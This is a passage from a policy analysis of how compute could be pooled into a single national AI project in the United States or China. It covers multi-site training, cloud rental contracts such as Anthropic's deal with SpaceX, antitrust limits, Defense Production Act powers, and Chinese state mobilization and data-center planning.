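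The experiments with HetCCL and H2 showed that different types of chip can share a training run, though at a much smaller scale than a national project. DiLoCo might make this easier. If each site has one type of chip and trains its own copy of the model, different types never have to exchange intermediate results. The sites only need to send their changes to the model in a common format, and a slower site can do fewer steps before each exchange. Engineers would still have to write and maintain a version of the training software for each type of chip.

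For Chinese chips, that software may be the larger obstacle. Epoch AI calls their programming tools bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek reportedly has no plans to train on its 160,000 Huawei chips and will use them to answer users' requests.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, a large training run on Chinese chips is possible, but we still wouldn't know how much compute the run wasted or how well it would work across several sites.

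### Work that needs no fast links

Much of an AI project's work can run on scattered sites with ordinary connections. Answering a user's request takes only the chips that hold one copy of the model. The same is true of running an automated researcher on the project's own code, so separate sites could together run a very large automated workforce. Small experiments also fit within one site.

Some training can also be spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so distant sites can do it and send back the results. They need a new copy of the model from time to time, but they don't have to exchange gradients at every step.

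American projects have an advantage in the largest training runs. If current trends hold, the largest run of 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Hyperion could hold a run of that size on one campus in early 2028. So could a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, for which Epoch AI projects 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028. The VNET campus would have less than a sixth of the required compute, based on the projection in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). A Chinese project would therefore need to train across multiple sites to attempt a run of this size.

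This has only a modest effect on u, the efficiency factor. Suppose a Chinese pool spends a fifth of its research compute on runs across many sites, at half the efficiency of an American project, and does everything else at 95% of that efficiency. Its average efficiency, u, is then 0.86. To match OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 56% of the chips inside China, compared with 81% if u were 0.6.

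Experiments near the size of the largest models could raise the requirement again, because they wouldn't fit on one Chinese site either. If half the pool's research compute had to be spread across sites, u would fall to about 0.73 and the share to 67%. The efficiencies in both cases are guesses, since no one has published a test at this scale.

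## Pooling through rental, purchase and merger

A developer that can't wait two years for a new data center can rent one that is already running. In May 2026, Anthropic rented a data center with about 300,000 H100e from a competitor, SpaceX, which promised to hand over the chips within the month. Rentals, purchases and mergers have been concentrating American compute without any government order.

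### How a large cloud contract works

A small customer can rent a few chips by the hour, but a frontier developer reserves a large block of capacity for years. The supplier owns, powers and repairs the chips, while the customer decides what they run. Anthropic, for example, can presumably move rented chips between research and serving customers whenever it likes.

Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Suppliers want these terms because they have to pay for the buildings and chips long before the rent comes in.

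The table lists Anthropic's main contracts with fixed or maximum amounts, based on Tom's Hardware's summary of the company's prospectus. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
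| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
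| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

Long contracts help a developer keep its compute but make it harder for others to gather more. Epoch AI notes that customers have already contracted for much of the cloud market for years ahead, though a leading developer may be able to buy those customers out.

Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centers that other companies operate for it. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that this separates its commitments for the buildings from those for the chips, which brings Anthropic a little closer to an owner's position.

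### Anthropic's rental of Colossus

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 because it had underestimated demand, and paying customers kept running into usage limits. It had planned for 10-fold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

SpaceX, by contrast, had computing capacity that it struggled to use. When it bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, it acquired a large data center called Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the rental partly to the site's mix of chip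 types, which made it unsuitable for training SpaceX's model, Grok. If these accounts are right, a national pool could be even harder to use, because it would combine the chips of several owners and makers, whereas Colossus 1 has one owner and contains only Nvidia chips.

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. Two weeks later it added newer chips in Colossus 2 to the deal, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal covers about 325,000 chips, so each one costs around $5.27 an hour. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

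The two companies then expanded the deal several times. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which SpaceX expects to do in December. That would be about $37 billion a year, over a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest compute deals.

It is also the easiest of the five to cancel. Either company can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so the rentals could end between April and June. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models, but it said this while arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic.

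In November, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting claimed the rental wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports Musk's reply that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Neither company is known to have given notice.

The deal made American compute somewhat more concentrated. Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 estimates reduces the number of equal-sized projects from 4.5 to 4.2. But OpenAI would still have been the largest project, with the same compute, so the largest project's share wouldn't have changed.

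The rental has also changed SpaceX's business. *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (Business Today) reports that the company's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a little over half of the company's total. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects, including its image generator. A competitor can thus become a supplier if renting out its chips earns more than using them.

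### Other contracts and mergers

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else but still finds it worthwhile to rent from SpaceX. It is SpaceX's other large customer and pays about $920 million a month (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, but Musk says it wants more compute (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

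OpenAI has added suppliers too, signing with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. It also expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion construction plan, with the investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. Meta has rented compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. Google rents compute to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta while competing with all three.

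Mergers have done less to concentrate frontier compute. SpaceX's merger with xAI, which valued the two companies at $1.25 trillion according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*, joined a rocket company to an AI developer. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of programming tools that already shared its compute, but neither deal combined two of the five leading developers.

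Buying one of those developers would now be extremely expensive. Reports before Anthropic's stock market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times. A buyer would probably also need the founders' consent, because they hold a special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects this share to let them largely run the company indefinitely.

### How fast the leaders' share could grow

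Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of how far concentration could go. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is then:

20% × (4/3)^t

The formula gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It has to fail soon afterwards, because it reaches 100% after 5.6 years.

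How quickly the two developers' share doubles depends heavily on the growth rates. If their compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the share would take four and a half years to double. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 might mean about 12 GW of power capacity, which would be growth of 2.5-fold a year, slower than before. More efficient chips would make its computing power grow faster than that, but perhaps not fourfold a year.

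The illustration also combines the compute of two competitors. OpenAI alone had 15 to 19% of American compute at the end of 2025. If its compute quadrupled each year while total American compute tripled, its share would reach 31 to 39% by mid-2028. Merging the five leading developers would have multiplied the largest project's compute by 3.5. Without a merger, OpenAI's share would take more than four years to grow by the same factor at these rates.

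Even a doubling of the largest project's share of American compute would make parity much harder for a poorer country, because the poorer country's break-even share would double too. If OpenAI had held twice its share at the end of 2025, the middle estimate of China's break-even share would have risen from 87% of the chips inside its borders to 174%.

### What could stop it

As long as the leaders use only a small part of the world's compute, they can grow by taking over capacity that others would have used. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

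Money could run out sooner, though probably not for Anthropic. Its commitments of $103 billion a year are well above its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion annualized. But Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and IBTimes UK reports that it raised about $81.3 billion more when it listed in November. Together, these sums would pay for those commitments for two years even with no revenue, although Anthropic has other costs and has promised to spend about $900 billion in total.

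Its suppliers may have more trouble. Musk claims that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend entirely on AI data centers, and Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) reports that he predicts mass failures among the more than 200 firms in the business. He has an interest in saying this, since SpaceX competes with these firms and has other income. If he is right, there would be less new construction, but the leaders might be able to rent or buy the failed companies' chips cheaply.

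Competing demand already makes it expensive for the leaders to increase their share. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, and they would have more reason to keep their chips if their own labs began to gain more from them. Anthropic warns investors that it would suffer if suppliers cut its compute or raised the price.

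Antitrust law mostly limits mergers. The Clayton Act prohibits American companies from making acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. They presume harm if a merger raises the total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If the five developers' compute were the market, the total would be about 2,200 before any merger. A merger of OpenAI and DeepMind would add almost 1,500 points, and even one between the two smallest projects would add more than 300.

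Regulators would more likely define the market by products such as chatbots or programming tools, which could give quite different numbers. Still, a merger between two leaders would probably face a long investigation and perhaps a lawsuit.

Rental is much less exposed to legal challenge, because the customer doesn't take over the supplier. Even close partnerships can escape merger control. In 2025, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. A court could still strike down an exclusive contract that shut out competitors, but for now the law makes rental the easiest way to pool compute.

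### Rental as a substitute for a state project

Rental is fast and doesn't require a political decision, but a developer can rent only what an owner is willing to give up. SpaceX was willing to rent out Colossus 1 partly because it couldn't use it well. Owners will tend to offer the chips that are least useful to them and keep their best-connected clusters. A state that can order companies to reassign compute could start with those clusters.

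Much of the rented compute also serves customers. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to relax usage limits, and a site with mixed chips suits that work better than large training runs. The rental may have helped its research indirectly, since Anthropic would otherwise have had to turn customers away or serve them with chips it used for research. But counting all 300,000 H100e as research compute would overstate the gain.

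A project that rents chips also doesn't get the owner's researchers, who stay with a competing project. Until AI systems do most of the research, renting therefore speeds up the project's work less than a merger would.

The market also supplies several leading developers at once. SpaceX rents compute to both Anthropic and Google, and Amazon rents it to both Anthropic and OpenAI. American compute could become concentrated in three or four projects without any of them approaching the size of a state project. Only a merger, or a developer able to outbid all the others for years, would change that.

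A project that depends on rented compute could also lose it when it is needed most. If a takeoff began in mid-2027, for example, SpaceX might conclude that its chips were worth more for its own research than the rent Anthropic pays, and it could take them back after 90 days. Contracts like the ones with Google and Amazon offer better protection, but a supplier might decide that breaking one was worth the damages.

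### Rental by Chinese developers

Anthropic's rental from SpaceX leaves the American national stock the same and changes only the project share, while ByteDance gains access to compute that China doesn't own when it rents a cluster in Malaysia. Rental therefore matters more to China, whose developers were renting about a million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, more than three times the size of Colossus 1.

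The American rental is also more secure for the country as a whole. If SpaceX ends its agreements with Anthropic, another American project will probably use the chips, whereas China loses the compute altogether if a foreign data center can't get a licence under the new American rental rule.

Chinese developers could also rent more compute from one another, but they have less money for it. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone will run at more than half the $70 billion that ByteDance considered spending on all its infrastructure in 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other unprofitable laboratories cannot afford to rent a large rival's whole data center, so probably only ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent could gather compute this way.

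## How the United States government could pool compute

A developer can rent chips only from a willing owner, but the American government has some ways to pool compute when owners refuse. The strongest currently lack a clear legal basis, and none can force researchers to work for the project. A president would therefore probably begin by offering money and requiring suppliers to fill the government's orders before other customers'.

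### Buying and subsidising compute

The mildest approach is to pay one developer to rent more chips. This requires only money from Congress, and the contract also brings in the developer's staff and code. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry for national defense, already allows purchases, loans and subsidies under Title III.

Anthropic's first rental from SpaceX cost about $5.27 per chip-hour, or $46,000 per chip per year. That price probably includes a large premium, so the table shows what several budgets could rent at the full price and at half of it.

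| Annual budget | Chips at $5.27 an hour | Chips at half that price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (DPA money in the 2025 budget law) | 22,000 | 43,000 |
| $30.4 billion (Pentagon's DPA request for fiscal 2027) | 660,000 | 1.3 million |
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP) | 2.6 million | 5.3 million |
| $244 billion (Apollo program's peak share of GDP) | 5.3 million | 10.6 million |

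With an Apollo-sized budget, the government could in principle rent about as many chips as the leading developers use. But other customers have already contracted for much of the available cloud capacity for years ahead, and a buyer of that size would push prices up.

Existing DPA money is far too small and has other uses. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has been drawing on the $1 billion fund for energy projects, with up to $425 million set aside for coal plants. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of the Pentagon's request is for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Title III purchases and subsidies above $50 million also normally need an act of Congress.

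The government could buy shares instead, as it did in 2025 when it took about a tenth of Intel. A tenth of Anthropic would cost $150 billion to $200 billion at the valuations reported before its listing, and the founders' special share would still let them run the company.

### A consortium of rivals

Companies could also keep their chips and agree to work together on a government-sponsored project. Antitrust law would normally be an obstacle, because competitors would be sharing research and dividing up work. But under Title VII of the DPA, the government can approve a "voluntary agreement" among competitors, which gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under it.

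Trump used this power for munitions makers in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the plan took nine months to prepare. The official responsible describes it in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* as a way to get companies' collective advice on supply problems, which is much less than putting their factories under one command.

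An AI agreement could go further and have every member lend compute to one training run. But a company could refuse to join, or join and keep its best researchers and methods to itself. The consortium would be a single project only if the members gave someone authority to direct their chips. The antitrust defense covers only actions within the approved agreement, so an excluded competitor could sue over anything beyond it.

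### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the strongest power the government could use quickly. It lets an agency give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to accept the order and fill it before unrated ones. When filling a rated order, the supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers.

The government could, for example, give OpenAI a rated contract to develop a model for the military. OpenAI could then place rated orders for compute with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would have to fill these orders before those of other customers, including Anthropic. The DPA shields suppliers from damages if they break other contracts in order to comply, so Anthropic's long-term agreements with Amazon and Google would give it little protection.

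Even one such transfer would change the comparison with China. If OpenAI had gained all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had 2.9 million H100e, 1.7 times its actual total. By the middle estimate, China would have had slightly less than that even if it had pooled every chip inside its borders and every chip its firms rented abroad.

This power has limits. The government or its contractor has to pay the supplier's usual price. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it only has to accept orders up to about the amount it sold. Google sells about half of its machine-learning compute through its cloud business, so it might be able to refuse orders for the other half unless the department directed otherwise.

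Title I also excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to make Anthropic's researchers work for OpenAI. It is less clear whether an order could cover code and model weights. A company that already sells access to a model may have to give the government priority, but it could argue that the weights themselves, or a newly trained version of the model, are products it has never sold.

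A company could also dispute the president's reasons in court. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president has to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chip prices are rising and developers are short of compute, so a court might well accept such a finding.

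H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents often declare national emergencies, so the restriction would be a modest obstacle.

Berg and Ho rely on the DPA to secure power for their national project. They suggest that the government could use the act to have its orders for generating equipment filled first. This seems realistic, since the government used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also suggest that the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants, but Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

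### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

In early December 2026 the Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. A clause in a stopgap spending bill had moved the date from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

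Congress had not agreed on the next extension of the DPA by 3 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had taken a first procedural step toward combining another stopgap funding bill with the annual defense policy bill. The previous year's defense bill extended the DPA, so this one could do the same. The main dispute is over the war with Iran. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that some Democrats want to withhold their votes unless the bill restricts funding for the war.

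A long lapse of the DPA seems unlikely. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

Agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse in the Defense Production Act. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, they can arguably still place new rated orders under open-ended contracts that already have a rating. If the government expected to need compute, it could therefore sign such contracts with cloud companies in advance.

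The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections of the act that never expire. They include those on voluntary agreements and protection from damages, so the government could still form a consortium even if other sections lapsed.

### Emergency powers and the steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to shut down the steel industry, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on behalf of the government.

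The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to order the seizure. No statute authorised it, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a similar power for labour disputes. The DPA still allowed requisition in 1952, but the government admitted it hadn't met the act's conditions.

Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

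A president who seized data centers today would probably be in a weak position under this test. Congress created a requisition power in 1950 and let it end three years later, which suggests it didn't want presidents to have that power permanently. Government lawyers could reply that letting a power expire isn't the same as prohibiting it. But Truman lost in court during a war, over steel that the army needed, so the urgency of an AI race might not be enough either.

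Declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has written into particular statutes, so it wouldn't by itself give the government authority to pool compute. The best known of these statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, mainly covers foreign property and transactions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests the justices are reluctant to read large economic powers into general wording.

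Two other laws do allow seizures, but they fit AI poorly. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is doubtful that a data center counts as such a facility. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles or materials for the armed forces, but a training run is not an article or a material, at least in the ordinary sense.

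An illegal seizure can still last a while. Truman's government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against it, and that much time could matter if an AI takeoff were fast.

### Taking property with compensation

Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by passing a new requisition law. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Once a statute authorises the taking, the owners can usually dispute only the price, and the government can use the property in the meantime.

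Congress could presumably write a requisition law that covers code and model weights as well as chips, because the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property since 1984. Researchers at the affected companies would still be free to resign.

The government could have to pay much more than the rent on the chips. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the owners could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. An AI company could make a similar claim, and its business may be worth far more than its hardware. Anthropic owns very few chips, but investors valued it at well over a trillion dollars.

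### What the government has done so far

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.

The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and a top DPA priority rating for their supplies. It didn't propose seizing anything, although the wording that Berg and Ho quote sounds like a plan for nationalisation.

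The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has come to a national AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It is meant to speed up science by connecting the department's supercomputers and data in a single platform, with AI companies as partners. The largest machine planned for the department's laboratories, Solstice, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e if they match the GB200. OpenAI's spending plan implies about 20 times as much compute by the end of 2026.

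The government came closest to compelling an AI company in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without those limits, or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products.

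Hegseth chose the label, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel label under a different law. The cases concerned the label, so no court decided whether the DPA can force a developer to change its model. The dispute is weak evidence about pooling because the Pentagon wanted different terms of use, not Anthropic's chips. It does show that an administration will threaten a leading developer and that the developer may sue.

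In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord as voluntary. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment alone gives Clayton no legal power over companies' chips. That power would have to come from a statute such as the Defense Production Act (DPA).

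None of these steps is known to have moved compute from one AI developer to another. Anthropic rented about 300,000 H100e from SpaceX without any of them.

### The political case for and against

A president who wanted a single project would have more influence than the statutes alone provide. AI companies need export licences, permits for power plants, government contracts and approval for mergers, and an administration can delay any of these. If intelligence agencies reported that China was about to take the lead, few executives would want to be seen refusing to help. Congress might also act quickly, given the large majorities for recent DPA measures.

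The meaning of "national defense" probably wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of the term. He means this as a criticism, but it also suggests that a president could apply the law to AI compute more easily than its wartime origins imply.

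Revenue is a strong reason to leave the companies alone. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year in the third quarter, more than twice the Pentagon's whole DPA request. Serving paying customers accounted for only about a quarter of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so turning them all away would add at most about two fifths to the compute for research, training and internal use. Taxpayers would also have to replace the lost revenue. A government would do better to keep the service running, which means keeping much of the commercial organisation.

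Shareholders would sue over any transfer that lowered the value of their companies. Foreign customers would worry that Washington could cut them off, and some would switch to Chinese models. The founders are also rivals, and they would have to accept that at most one of them would lead.

Staff would be the hardest part of a pooled project for the government to command. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Researchers in a national project would have fewer places to go, because no other American developer would have comparable compute. They could still retire, go abroad or work without enthusiasm. Losing rival developers' researchers would cancel much of the gain from pooling those developers' chips, at least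 until AI systems did most of the research.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, which could cancel part of the gain from pooling. The size of this loss would depend on how the government ran the project. The original Manhattan Project left much of the work to contractors such as DuPont, but it mostly built new plants and didn't have to merge existing competitors.

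### Is a single American project inevitable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to conclude that superintelligence was too important to national security to leave to start-ups.

Forethought argues that centralization is plausible but not inevitable. It says rising training costs would not necessarily leave room for only one project, because two projects can share the market and both cover their costs if revenue is more than double the cost of training. Consistent with this, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 while competing with several other developers. Costs could still outgrow revenue if each new generation of models needs far more compute.

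Another argument is that the first project to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought thinks the government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute. The government would have to put these measures in place before the lead opened up. Officials might also prefer to keep a large US lead instead of spreading the technology behind it.

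The last argument is that national security will force the government to take over. Forethought replies that officials can get what they need through defense contracts and partnerships, as they do for most military technology. A bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, but the government keeps only the final design secret and leaves the rest of the industry in private hands. The comparison holds if AI needs a lot of secret adaptation before the military can use it. If a general model can plan a cyberattack or design a weapon as soon as its training ends, it is closer to a nuclear bomb, and officials have more reason to control the whole process.

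Even then, officials could control the leading developer without pooling anyone's compute. They could put security staff in its offices, approve its releases and decide who may use its best model. That would satisfy much of the demand for secrecy and leave the largest project's share of American chips unchanged.

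## How the Chinese state could pool compute

China's leaders face few of the legal obstacles that would slow an American president, and no Chinese court is likely to stop them from taking over a company's data centers. But putting the country's chips under one project would still be difficult in practice, because many of the chips that the state controls directly are poorly suited to frontier AI, and private companies hold many of the best ones.

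### What the state can order

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives the government its broadest formal power over private property. If the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened, the standing committee of the national legislature can declare a general or partial mobilization. The government can then requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation.

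China's leaders could presumably treat an American lead in AI as a security threat. But a mobilization would look like preparation for war, and the state could requisition only the roughly 3 million H100e inside China, not the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Matching OpenAI's expected research compute at the end of 2026 would take about all of that domestic compute.

The state also has quieter ways to influence companies. The Communist Party has committees inside most large firms. In a state company, the committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it has no formal say over strategy, but it gives officials information and a way to apply pressure. State investors also bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained a seat on its board.

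Regulation gives the state more power than that small shareholding does. Companies must register public generative AI services with regulators, and 748 services had been registered by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The next year, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. But stopping a company is easier than making it work well with its competitors. A project that took ByteDance's and Alibaba's chips would also need their engineers to cooperate, which the government couldn't guarantee by ordering it.

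The state could direct new chips to one project instead of taking existing ones from many others. It already influences which chips companies buy, for example by keeping out Nvidia's H200. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review in May 2026, which could open more sensitive sectors to them. Officials could go further and decide which company gets most of Huawei's chips. Planning agencies could favour that company's sites when they approve data centers, and state investment funds could help pay for those sites. The state's semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024.

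The most convenient route may be through guidelines that the Party and the cabinet published in October 2026. Under these, a company's research project can become a national project if it meets a strategic need, and capable private companies can lead national research tasks, according to etnet's *將符合國家戰略需求企業研發項目，按程序上升為國家項目* (2026). The government could make ByteDance's AI programme a national project and give it money and first claim on new chips. The project could then grow without the government seizing anything, but it wouldn't gain the chips that Alibaba and Tencent already have.

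### From "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to a national network

China's largest effort to coordinate its data centers, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", began as a way to use cheap land and power. Most demand for computing is in the wealthy east, while the west has plentiful renewable energy and a cooler climate. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, traces the effort to a 2020 plan by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency. The government launched the project in February 2022 with eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters. It resembles earlier projects that moved water, electricity and natural gas across the country.

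Direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024. State telecom operators are probably the leading investors, although Huawei and ByteDance have also invested heavily. In December 2023, five agencies expanded the project into a plan for a national computing network, according to UDN's *一體化算力網 2025年成型*. One of their targets was to cut the delay between hubs to 20 milliseconds in demonstration areas by the end of 2025. The NDRC says all eight hubs now meet this standard (黃 2026, *發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*).

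In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a much larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The government would link the scattered centers into one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds.

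The plan was at an early stage, and Avcioglu (2026) noted that officials hadn't confirmed it. It didn't include spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg said it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centers. Planned spending comes to about $59 billion a year, less than the $70 billion that ByteDance alone considered spending in 2026.

The NDRC has since cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan of investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). This is twice what Bloomberg reported, but the two figures may cover different things, so the larger one doesn't confirm the draft plan.

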